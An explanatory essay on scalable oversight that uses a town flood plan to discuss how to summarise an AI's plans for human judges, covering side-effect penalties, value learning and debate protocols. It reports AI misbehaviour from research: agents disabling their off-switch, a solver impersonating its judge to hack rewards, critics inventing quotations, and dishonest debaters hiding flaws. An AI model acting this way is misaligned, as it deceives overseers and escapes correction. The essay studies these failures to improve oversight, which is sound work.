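People can sometimes avoid the problem by finding a way to observe something directly. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, whose position astronomers calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. But they doubt that people will ever be able to directly observe everything they want to know about.

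Experiments with language models have given mixed results. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* describes experiments in which researchers trained models to keep a secret and had another AI try to guess it. Many of their techniques helped. In two of three settings, the best ones didn't read the model's internal state but used methods such as writing the start of its answer. In the third, tools that read the internal state worked better. These secrets were easier targets than ELK's because the researchers had put them there and could check every guess.

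Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for tasks that people can't supervise in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Some of these methods use no human answers. Others train a model on easy questions in the hope that it will also answer hard ones correctly, which is much like how the reporter is trained. The team built datasets around three realistic difficulties and tried combining methods. No technique reliably did well on all three.

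*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes another approach, in which a model learns during training to behave appropriately for evaluators of varying quality. Developers then ask it to behave as it would for an ideal evaluator. No ideal evaluator is available during training, so this depends on the model extending the pattern correctly. It might instead learn what impresses better and better evaluators, which would make it a more sophisticated human simulator.

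### What a better summary could fix

A better summary helps most with the number of facts. If the selector identifies the one terrible fact and has no incentive to hide it, it can put that fact at the top of the list, which raises the judge's chance of seeing it from 2% to nearly 100%. The selector can also merge facts, so that a thousand entries about which houses flood become a single number. But merging can remove important details, since "12 houses flood" doesn't show that all 12 are on the street where people can least afford to move.

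A summary can reveal facts that people would otherwise miss only if the world model forecasts them. If the model forecasts the water level on the farms upstream, the summary can include it even though no gauge will ever measure it. This is an advantage over rating what has already happened, when people have only the records that somebody kept. But if the model forecasts only gauge readings or news reports, the summary can't show the flooded fields. It could still warn that nobody will be measuring the water there, so that residents don't mistake a lack of reports for good news.

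A summary cannot give the judge a concept they lack, whichever facts it includes, but it can often describe the harm by its effects. A townswoman judging a new water supply in 1840 knew nothing about bacteria, but she would have understood "two hundred more people will die of cholera" and rejected the plan. Christiano and colleagues make a related point about the vault. People can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works if a reporter answers "no" when asked whether the video shows what is really happening, but they need to be able to trust the reporter.

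## Rules for choosing which consequences to show

A town council might read twenty facts about a flood plan but not a thousand, so the system needs a rule for choosing which ones to show. One rule is to leave out everything that would be the same if the AI did nothing. The system makes two forecasts, one with the plan and one without it, and lists the differences. For plan A, the higher river wall, the list would include the houses kept dry, the cost and the flooding of farms upstream, but not the age of the church or the price of bread.

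### Measures of side effects

Researchers developed this kind of comparison for another purpose, which was to penalise an AI for side effects without listing every possible one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to cross a room where a vase stands in the shortest path. They compare the changes the agent makes with a baseline and subtract a penalty for them from its reward. Ideally the penalty is large enough that the agent walks round the vase, but small enough that an agent asked for an omelette still breaks the eggs.

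Their measure of change depends on what the agent could still bring about. If the agent needs N steps to turn situation x into situation y, the reachability of y is

R(x, y) = γ^N

where γ is slightly below 1. If the agent can never get to y, the reachability is 0. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

penalty = average over all y of max(R(baseline, y) − R(now, y), 0)

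A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, whereas the relative reachability penalty rises with the amount of damage.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of situations. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designers give the agent a set of extra goals. The agent works out how well it could achieve each goal after taking action a, written Q(a), and how well it could achieve it after doing nothing. The penalty adds up the changes, whether they are gains or losses:

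penalty(a) = Σ |Q(a) − Q(nothing)|

Here is how this might look for plan A, with invented figures.

| Goal | After doing nothing | After plan A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the district's homes dry | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| Grow crops upstream | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Build houses behind the wall | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| Run the school | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The penalty is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2. Turner and colleagues would then divide it by the total in the "doing nothing" column, 2.4, to get 0.5.

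Both teams use only the total of the changes, but the separate changes could also help to choose which facts to show. A summary with room for two would show the effects on homes and on crops upstream. It should include gains as well as losses. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, an agent penalized only for losses disabled its own off-switch, because staying switched on didn't reduce its ability to do anything. A list of only the town's losses could similarly leave out "the AI now controls every floodgate on the river".

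A good penalty may not make a good summary. Turner and colleagues generated their extra goals at random, and five of them were enough to produce cautious behaviour in a small grid world. A random goal for the town might concern the amount of gravel within ten metres of the bridge. Such a goal can contribute to a useful total penalty, but people wouldn't want to read about it in a summary. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from people how much weight each situation deserves, which would help in choosing the consequences to show.

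A second difficulty is that both measures track what the AI could do afterwards. If a very capable AI could restore the flooded farms within a year, the flood would hardly change its own abilities. The farmers couldn't restore them, so a list meant for people should be based on what the people affected can still do.

Later work doesn't depend on goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, accept any set of evaluators that return a number, and penalise actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default action. If one evaluator scored farming and another housing, the biggest change in score would indicate which topic a summary should cover. Overman and Bayati use the scores only to restrain an AI. In their tests on coding tasks and text games, the rate of violations came close to their target.

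### Compared with what?

If the baseline is the world as it is today, the list will include every change that would have happened anyway. Residents might blame the wall for the loss of a shop that was already about to close. An AI penalized for such changes may also try to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with either of the two penalties took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

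Comparing the plan with what would happen if the AI never did anything solves this but creates another problem, **offsetting**. In a second test, the belt carried a vase that would break at the end, and the agent earned a reward for taking it off. An agent with the do-nothing baseline often took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline. A summary with this baseline could hide the same behavior. If a plan saves forty houses from the river and then ruins them with a burst reservoir, the number of ruined houses is the same as in the baseline, so the list shows no difference.

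Both teams prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalized only once for moving the vase and has no reason to put it back. Turner and colleagues' full method, which uses this baseline, passed all five of their tests, but these were tiny grid worlds. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, once a builder has torn down the old river wall, doing nothing would leave a gap in the defences, so almost any way of finishing the job looks harmless by comparison.

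A summary of a whole plan should probably compare it with the AI doing nothing, and also show the worst things that the plan leaves unchanged. For example, if sixty houses flood with or without the plan, the comparison alone would omit the flooding, even though it matters to the people in those houses.

### When almost everything is different

Even with the right baseline, small causes eventually change almost everything. Building the wall sends lorries through the town for two years. The lorries delay people by a few minutes, so couples conceive different children than they otherwise would have. A century later, the town may consist mostly of people who would not have existed without the wall. A complete list of differences would then be nearly as long as a description of the whole town.

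The solution is to compare probabilities instead of single forecasts. For any fact f, the system can compute

P(f given the plan) − P(f given the baseline)

and list only facts where the gap is large. The wall may change who becomes mayor in 2090, but it doesn't make any particular sort of mayor more likely, so that fact drops out. The flooded farms stay in.

This works less well when the system has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of simulations. Suppose it runs 100 with the plan and 100 without, and checks 1,000 facts that each have a 50% chance of being true whether or not the plan is carried out. Roughly 50 of them will seem to differ by 14 percentage points or more by chance. A real 2% risk that the wall collapses would turn up in about two of the simulations with the plan and look like noise. The rule would need to make extra allowance for rare disasters, which requires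 some criterion for what counts as a disaster.

### What people have concepts for

The differences may also be in a form that people can't understand. A world model might forecast water pressure at 40,000 points, when a resident wants to know whether her cellar will flood. A second rule therefore uses a model of what people care about to select the differences that matter to them and describe these in terms they would use.

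John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, explains in his essay *The Pointers Problem* why it is hard to choose which consequences to show. People mostly value things they infer, such as other people's happiness, rather than things they observe directly. They want even strangers they will never meet to be happy, not just to look happy. But "happiness" is a variable in a person's own picture of the world. The pointers problem is to find what that variable corresponds to in the real world or in an AI's model of it.

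People sometimes value things that don't exist. For example, someone may sincerely want ghosts to be happy. The AI's predictions may be wrong if it uses that person's picture of the world, but if it uses its own, the happiness of ghosts may be undefined.

In the flood example, residents might say that plan C must not break up their community. The AI's model contains addresses, phone calls and shopping trips. Under the plan, perhaps 70% of the families would still live within a ten-minute walk of each other, but half of the local clubs would close. Whether this breaks up the community depends on whether the residents meant living near each other or keeping their clubs, and they may never have had to decide.

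Asking people helps only partly, because a system that selects what they care about needs a lot of information about their values before it asks anything. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but the person won't notice it unless the AI already treats it as important enough to show. If mass graves appear only in pictures of news broadcasts, the AI may learn that people dislike seeing mass graves in the news.

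Watching what people do also leaves gaps in what we know about their values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes this as underdetermination, meaning that many different values fit the same evidence. For example, we can't learn from a townsman's choices how much he values the happiness of people those choices never affect, yet he might well object to a plan that hurt them.

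In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Abram Demski argued that designers shouldn't impose a translation between the two pictures of the world. People already have experience of valuing something that turns out not to exist, and the AI should learn how they would want to handle such cases. Suppose residents want to protect the river's natural course, and the AI knows that monks dug it in the thirteenth century. Some residents might stop caring if they learned this, while others might say they had always meant the river they grew up with. The system could include in the summary both "changes the natural course" and the fact that monks dug it, and predict how residents would react. It shouldn't drop the first because the river has no natural course.

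### Effects at a distance

There is some reason to hope that people and AIs will share many concepts. Wentworth points out that the concept of a tree describes a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, so even an alien could notice that studying one tree provides information about others. He discusses such "natural abstractions", and how they relate to an AI's impact on the world, in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022).

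The idea is useful for summaries because most details stop mattering a short distance away. The position of each stone in the new wall makes no practical difference to someone who lives 20 kilometres downstream. The wall affects her through how much water arrives and when, so the system can replace thousands of facts about stones and currents with one graph of the river's flow. This shortens the list without hiding anything she would experience.

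This doesn't work for every effect. A single sentence in a compensation contract can matter to a farm for fifty years, even if the lawyer wrote it far away. People also care about some things that have almost no effect elsewhere. If the wall's foundations destroy a family grave, that doesn't change the river's flow or affect anyone downstream, so a summary that kept only facts with distant effects would omit it.

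### Stopping at a date

The list gets even shorter if the system drops effects more than a set number of years away, say ten. This leaves out the least reliable part of the forecast, but the choice of cutoff can determine whether the plan is rejected.

Suppose floods cost the town $10 million a year. The wall cuts this to $5 million for fifteen years. After that, average damage rises to $14 million a year because people have built so much behind the wall. Leaving aside the cost of construction, the wall has saved $50 million after ten years, so a summary that covered only those years would make it look like a very good plan. But the total saving falls to $15 million after thirty years, and after forty the wall has cost the town $25 million.

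Turner and colleagues' experiments produced a small example of this mistake in a grid world where the agent shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within the first two steps. An agent that compared only the immediate effects of each action disabled the switch, because the shutdown this prevented was still a step away. An agent that forecast nine steps ahead left the switch alone.

In Hibbard's design, each tour of the future covers only a short stretch of time. A tour of the town in year thirty might show the families from plan C comfortably settled, but not the five years some of them spent in temporary housing. The AI adds up scores over time, so the bad years can still count through earlier tours. Hibbard suggests discounting later scores only slightly, so that long-term consequences keep their weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, an effect thirty years away counts for 74%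 as much as an immediate one, compared with 4% for a factor of 0.9.

He also sees the interval between an action and its outcome as time to warn people. A better forecaster could warn them of an unwanted outcome earlier, giving them longer to avoid it. But he thinks the "nonlinear instability of our universe" makes perfect prediction impossible, so there is a limit to how far ahead any AI can usefully predict.

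A single date for all facts is therefore a poor choice. Engineers can usefully predict a wall's condition forty years ahead, but local politics is hard to predict even ten years ahead. The horizon for each kind of fact could depend on how far ahead the model can forecast it. The summary could also include any irreversible change, no matter when its effects arrive. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses irreversibility as a filter in a simulated office, where an AI supervisor reviews an agent's work before every action that the agent can't undo. In the town's case, the summary would include demolishing the low-lying district for this reason alone.

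### The facts that would change the verdict

All of these rules can leave too many facts. If the summary has room for k of them, a natural choice is the k facts that bring people's judgement of the summary as close as possible to their judgement of the full outcome. As a formula, which is an illustration and not taken from the literature, the system picks the summary s, with at most k facts, that minimises

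|d(s) − d(o)|

As before, d(s) is the share of people who dislike the summary, and d(o) is the share who would dislike the whole outcome if they could take it all in.

Suppose 40% of people dislike plan A when they know only that the town will raise its wall. The plan has five consequences, and learning about each one changes that share by a fixed amount.

| Consequence | Effect on the share who dislike the plan |
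|---|---|
| Farms upstream flood | +0.25 |
| Houses in the district stay dry | −0.20 |
| The wall blocks the view of the river | +0.10 |
| Local taxes rise | +0.08 |
| The town gets a new footpath | −0.05 |

Together they add 0.18, so d(o) = 0.58. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the town should reject the plan. Now let k = 2. Of the ten possible pairs, these four are the most instructive.

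| Facts shown | d(s) | Distance from 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Farms and houses | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Farms and view | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Farms and footpath | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| View and taxes | 0.58 | 0 |

Showing the two facts with the largest effects, the farms and the houses, would lead the town to accept a plan that it should reject. The formula instead picks the view and the taxes, because the same share of people would dislike that summary as would dislike the full outcome. But the summary leaves out the flooded farms and the dry houses, and mostly different people dislike it. Upstream farmers, for example, have no reason to object to a blocked view. A better formula would compare judgements of the summary and the full outcome separately for each group or person, so that the farmers' objections to the full outcome also had to appear in their response to the summary.

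The bigger problem is that the formula is circular. Calculating the distance requires d(o), and a system that already had d(o) could apply the rejection rule directly, without a summary.

A partial solution is to estimate the effect of each fact separately. The system predicts people's judgement of a very short description, adds one fact, and predicts it again. For 1,000 facts this takes 1,001 predictions, whereas judging every possible summary of twenty facts would take about 3 × 10^41. These predictions can be compared with real answers, unlike a prediction of d(o), because people only have to read one extra sentence. A survey would need about 1,500 people for each of the two descriptions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in dislike from 40% to 45% by the usual statistical standard, so the town could afford to check only a few of the facts this way.

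### Two facts that are harmful only together

This fails when facts matter mainly in combination, as when the clinic moves across the river and the bridge closes at high water. Adding either fact alone barely changes the verdict, but adding both might raise dislike by 0.40.

The system could instead start with the full list and remove one fact at a time. Removing either the clinic or the bridge would lower dislike by 0.40, so both would stand out. But this requires judgements of the full list, which brings back the circularity. It would also miss cases where either of two facts is bad enough on its own to get the plan rejected, because removing one would leave the other.

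Another option is to test each fact in random summaries of twenty facts. Summaries that mention the clinic would include the other fact in the pair only 1.9% of the time, so the clinic's average effect would be 0.40 × 0.019, or less than one percentage point. Testing every pair directly would take 499,500 comparisons, and testing every group of three would take about 166 million.

The world model can narrow this down. It already represents how people get to the clinic, so it can forecast "nobody in the old town can reach a doctor for six days a year" as a separate consequence, which would score highly. The system would find this consequence only if it looked for effects on things people value, such as access to a doctor, so it would still need a decent model of what people care about.

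### Choosing questions before knowing the answers

The published method closest to the "at most k facts" rule avoids the circularity by considering every answer people might give. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh) describes a robot that has to reach a switch. It could cross a clean carpet, move boxes or open doors, but it doesn't know which of these its user would mind. It treats every such change as forbidden until the user allows it, and may ask about at most k of them.

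The robot first drops questions that can't matter. It drops those about one box and one door because no best route would disturb them, whatever the user said about the others. It then chooses the set of k questions with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most it could lose by asking that set instead of a better one.

In the town example, suppose a plan that floods farmland is worth 10 and a plan that closes a footpath is worth 6. Without permission for either, the AI can achieve only 0, and it may ask one question. If it asks about the footpath, the worst case is that people refuse but would have allowed the farmland plan, so it loses 10. If it asks about the farmland, the worst case is that people refuse but would have allowed the footpath plan, so it loses 6. The AI therefore asks about the farmland, because the worst-case loss is smaller.

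This method doesn't need to predict the verdict, but it needs a complete list of the features that a plan might change. It also assumes that permission for one change doesn't depend on another. Zhang and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails, in which a user might not mind open interior doors as long as the exterior doors stay closed. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a later paper by the same team, presents a method for choosing questions that aims to use as few as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists.

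### Finding what a person should check

Users of coding agents face a similar selection problem, because an agent may make hundreds of small decisions and the user has time to check only a few. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses real material to test how well language models make this selection. Its benchmark measures how well they pick out the decisions a user should verify, along with the evidence for them.

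One part of the benchmark uses recorded sessions in which a user later objected to an agent's action, such as a clean-up step that risked deleting saved data. The monitoring model is given only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision the user objected to. The objection gives the researchers a standard without anyone having to judge the whole session in advance. Human reviewers reached final agreement on the labels for 93 of 100 sessions.

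The test covered eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. On these sessions, none scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures, even with the team's own method, which groups the evidence by what the agent was doing and improved results in most settings. Current models therefore miss many of the decisions that users later complained about. The test can't measure how often models miss harms that no user noticed, and all of its tasks are in software, where the evidence is written down.

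People don't always know what information they need until they have seen some of it. In a study for *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants found an agent's work easier to verify when the system divided it into steps. But the fixed explanation beside each step was often not enough, and three participants wanted to ask follow-up questions. A council could likewise read ten facts about plan A and then ask for more. A judgement model that predicts the council's rating from the first ten facts would not account for what the council might have learned by asking where the water goes.

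## Letting AI systems argue over which consequences matter

A council that reads ten facts about plan A may never ask where the water goes, but a second AI system could raise the question. The first system defends the plan, the second looks for the consequence the council would most object to, and the council examines only the point the two systems disagree about. Unlike a fixed rule for choosing facts, this gives the second system an incentive to look for what the summary left out.

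### A dispute over plan B

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this idea into a game. Two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training makes each AI better at winning. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend something false. The design depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle.

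Suppose the question is whether plan B, which diverts floodwater onto farmland, harms the farmers in any way beyond flooding their fields for a few days. The defender says that they lose the use of their fields for ten days in a wet year and receive compensation for it. The critic answers that they lose something in dry years too, because the agreement limits what they can build. The defender replies that the limit covers only houses, so a farmer can still put up a barn. The critic says that clause 14 forbids any new building. The judge can see who is right by reading clause 14, without reading the other sixty pages or knowing anything about rivers.

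The same game can pick the worst consequence out of a long list. Suppose the defender must start by naming the consequence of the plan that the judge would mind most. If it names a milder one, the critic can name something worse and win, so a perfect defender names the worst. The judge then only has to compare two facts instead of reading almost the whole list. The critic can also name a harm that arises from a combination of two harmless-looking facts, such as the clinic moving across the river and the bridge closing at high water.

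All this requires a critic that knows about the harm and a judge who can check the last fact. As Irving and colleagues point out, it's useless to debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. The judge can open a contract today, but she can't see what the river will be like in thirty years. So a debate about a forecast has to end on something she can check now, such as a measurement or a single step of the calculation.

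### Why one line of argument can be enough

The full case for and against a plan is a tree of claims, objections and replies. With ten possible statements at each of six turns, the tree contains a million complete lines of argument, and the judge reads one. That line is evidence about the rest because each side chose its strongest statement at each turn. A defender with a better reply than the one about barns would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching two professionals play Go. An amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

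They make the point precise by replacing the judge with a computer program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If one AI makes a statement x and H checks it, the pair can answer any question of the form "is there an x that H accepts?" Adding a critic who replies with y changes this to "is there an x that H accepts whatever y the critic says?" More turns add more layers:

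∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The theorem assumes that each AI plays optimally, finding a winning statement whenever one exists, which could take unlimited computing power. It also assumes that H never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve it.

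One of their examples applies directly to forecasts. Suppose the defender predicts the state of the river 1,024 hours ahead and also gives its state at the halfway point. The critic says which half contains an error, the defender gives the river's state at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After ten halvings they disagree about a single hour, which the judge can check.

This works only if chance plays no part. A dishonest defender could choose the weather so that every hour looks plausible but the whole sequence doesn't. For example, if each hour independently has a 90% chance of being dry, the probability of a hundred dry hours in a row is about 1 in 38,000. The critic could sometimes expose this with a statistic such as total rainfall, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a statistic always exists, and they left the general problem open. This is a serious gap for the five-step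 procedure, which needs the probabilities of different outcomes as well as one possible story.

### Assistants that help a person judge

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes giving the judge helpers instead of opponents. In reward modelling, a person gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a reward model learns from this feedback what the person wants, and the agent trains on the model's rewards. The person only has to evaluate outcomes, and doesn't have to work out which of the agent's many actions led to a good result, as she might if she had to rate the actions. This is an advantage over action approval if outcomes are easier to evaluate than good behaviour is to produce.

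Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, though not all, evaluating an answer is easier than producing it. For example, the answer "Yes, the wall is safe" may be as hard to check as it was to work out. They think evaluation becomes the easier task again if the AI also has to explain its answer, since an explanation is usually easier to evaluate than to produce.

For outcomes too complex to evaluate directly, one proposal is to apply the method recursively. Agents that a person has already trained this way help her evaluate outcomes while she trains the next agent. The job of judging plan B might be split up as follows.

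| Smaller question | What an assistant does | What the person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Do farmers lose anything in dry years? | finds the clauses that restrict the land | whether the clauses mean what the assistant claims |
| How deep will the fields flood? | compares the model's past forecasts with flood records | a few forecasts against the records |
| Does the compensation cover the losses? | lists each farm's losses and payments | the sums for a few farms |

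The person trains each assistant on cases she can check, such as old contracts she has read. She then uses the assistants' reports to rate whole outcomes, and trains the planning AI on those ratings. If comparing forecasts with records is still too hard for her to supervise, she can split that job too and start with simpler assistants.

Errors accumulate in such a tree. If five questions each split into five more, and each of the 25 assistants is independently right 95% of the time, the chance that at least one report is wrong is 72%. Splitting can also hide a harm that spans two questions, as with the clinic and the bridge.

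### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A critic or an assistant is supposed to find the flaw in a bad case, but sometimes nobody can. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is a flaw somewhere, but finding it would take an impractical amount of computation. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats such arguments as the main way debate could give the wrong result.

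*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses an example about prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Two debaters are given a number that is the product of two enormous primes. Both can tell from a quick test that the number isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of the claims about the ranges is false, but the opponent can't show which without finding a factor. A widely used form of encryption relies on how difficult that is.

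Something similar could happen with plan A. The defender claims that the higher wall won't flood any farm upstream, and splits this into ten claims, one for each stretch of the river. The critic can show that the displaced water must flood a farm along one stretch but can't tell which. It has to pick one claim to challenge, and nine times out of ten the claim it picks is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments arose in earlier experiments without anyone planting them.

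*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents a debate method that guarantees the honest side an advantage even when that side has limited computing power. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. For a flood plan, this loses much of the benefit of examining only the disputed point.

### Putting a probability on every claim

In the 2025 design, the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too low or too high. The debate continues inside that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge. In a simplified version with one round, the prover's reward for saying "too low" is

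(1 if the subclaim is true, 0 if it is false) − the estimator's probability

and the sign flips if it says "too high".

In the flood example, the estimator predicts with certainty that exactly one of the ten stretches will flood but can't identify which one, so it gives each claim of "this stretch stays dry" a probability of 0.9. The prover can't identify it either, so it picks a stretch at random and challenges 0.9 as too low. It gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The estimator can reject the overall claim without locating the flaw, and the prover gains nothing by hiding it.

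A dishonest estimator could abuse this. If all ten stretches really do stay dry, it can still give each one 0.9 and insist that one of them must flood. Each probability is off by only 0.1, but together they deny a true claim. The protocol therefore makes later rounds worth more, so that an honest prover can profit from small errors. It also requires the argument to be stable. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being changed from its true answer, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most

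ρ × ε

If ten stretches must all stay dry, ρ is 10, because a 1% doubt about each can add up to a 10% doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example that is less sensitive to small doubts. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are.

The paper proves that an honest prover can win against any estimator if its argument is stable and it can answer every subclaim. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable, without needing vastly more computing power. The design is therefore cautious, since it rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments. The July 2026 version corrects a faulty definition of stability that the main theorem of an earlier preprint relied on.

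The caution may be a problem for flood plans, because "nothing terrible happens" is true only if every item on a long list is fine. Suppose the prover divides a list of 1,024 facts in half ten times. Each split has a ρ of 2, so the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1 ÷ 2¹¹, or about 0.0005, while the final round can be worth up to 1. An advantage that small might easily get lost in the noise of training.

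### People who judged debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate and related methods on 507 people, using scientific and technological developments that few people know well. The team balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Participants in one group chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Another group instead questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements.

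| What people used | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains from debate were statistically significant, but individual judges still got more than 40% of answers wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61% chose correctly overall, rising to 74% among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy.

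AI judges were less consistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. If a judgement model reads debates in place of the townspeople, a debate that would have corrected them might mislead the model. Irving and colleagues had suggested training a model to predict human verdicts on debates and checking it by showing the same debates to people, which is safer than asking a language model for its own verdict.

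The results from 2023 and 2024 depended largely on what the judge could see. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge hadn't read. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge the question directly, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The dispute over clause 14 resembles the favourable case, because the debaters have read the agreement and the judge hasn't.

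The design of the experiments may also explain some of the early advantage over a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the adviser in these comparisons had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In the experiments with people, the adviser caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

### When a critic helps a weaker AI

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoided this by letting the stronger AI defend its own solution. A critic, free to agree or disagree, then argued its view to a weaker AI judge. On programming problems and visual puzzles, the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many correct ones as before, which is the kind of improvement a procedure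 for rejecting bad plans needs.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to accept the critic's objection without checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that one critique without rebuttals gave almost all the benefit. If the same holds for plans, a town could get most of the value by adding just one paragraph of objections to each summary. Earlier studies they review found that AI critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented problems.

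AIs can also help a weak judge by narrowing down their disagreement. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two AIs with different answers to an expert-level question look for the premise or step they really disagreed about. Each could adopt the other's answer. Judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate in which neither AI could change its answer. But the method assumes broadly honest AIs, and an AI trying to get its own plan approved has little reason to concede. If both AIs settle on the same wrong answer, the judge will probably accept it.

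Unlike these studies, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained AIs to win, using mathematics problems with known answers. One copy of a model wrote solutions, another criticised them, and a weaker model decided whether each solution was correct. The team used the known answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. After 30% of training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained much more reliable, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training directly on the correct answers gave an accuracy of 77.3%.

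The critic also learned tricks. It won almost every time by writing long critiques until the team limited their length. Against a weaker judge, it made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions didn't change what it eventually learned, because it earned rewards only for persuading the judge that solutions were wrong. A critic trained this way might invent a clause 14, so the judge has to check the agreement.

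### Agreeing on the facts but not on the verdict

All these experiments used questions with right answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that debate may work differently for value judgements, where an AI judge has no objective truth to help it tell sound reasoning from persuasion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) requires human verification for tasks with subjective or fuzzy descriptions. But one person's verification doesn't show what a town thinks. After reading clause 14, a farmer and a resident of the low-lying district may agree on every fact about plan B and still disagree about whether dry houses are worth the loss of new barns.

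One solution is to let the debate settle only the facts, then pass them to a judgement model that predicts the spread of judgements. The debaters still influence the verdict through the facts they choose. In the earlier example, 40% of people dislike plan A before they hear about any consequences. The critic's three facts raise this share by 25, 10 and 8 percentage points, and the defender's two lower it by 20 and 5. Dislike is 45% if each side presents one fact and 50% if each presents two. The plan passes a threshold of 0.5 in both cases, although 58% of people would dislike it if they knew all five facts. Giving both sides equal time helps the defender here because the plan has more drawbacks than advantages.

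Irving and colleagues suggest a better way to combine many considerations, in which one side, the defender, states a total and the other, the critic, can challenge any part of it. Suppose the defender claims that 45% would dislike the full outcome. It has to give a figure for each fact, and since the true total is 58%, at least one figure must be wrong. Perhaps it claims that the blocked view makes no difference, when it adds 10 points. The critic challenges that figure, and the town surveys about 400 people who are told about the blocked view and about 400 who aren't. The dispute is now about how people react to a blocked view, so the judge doesn't have to decide how bad one is.

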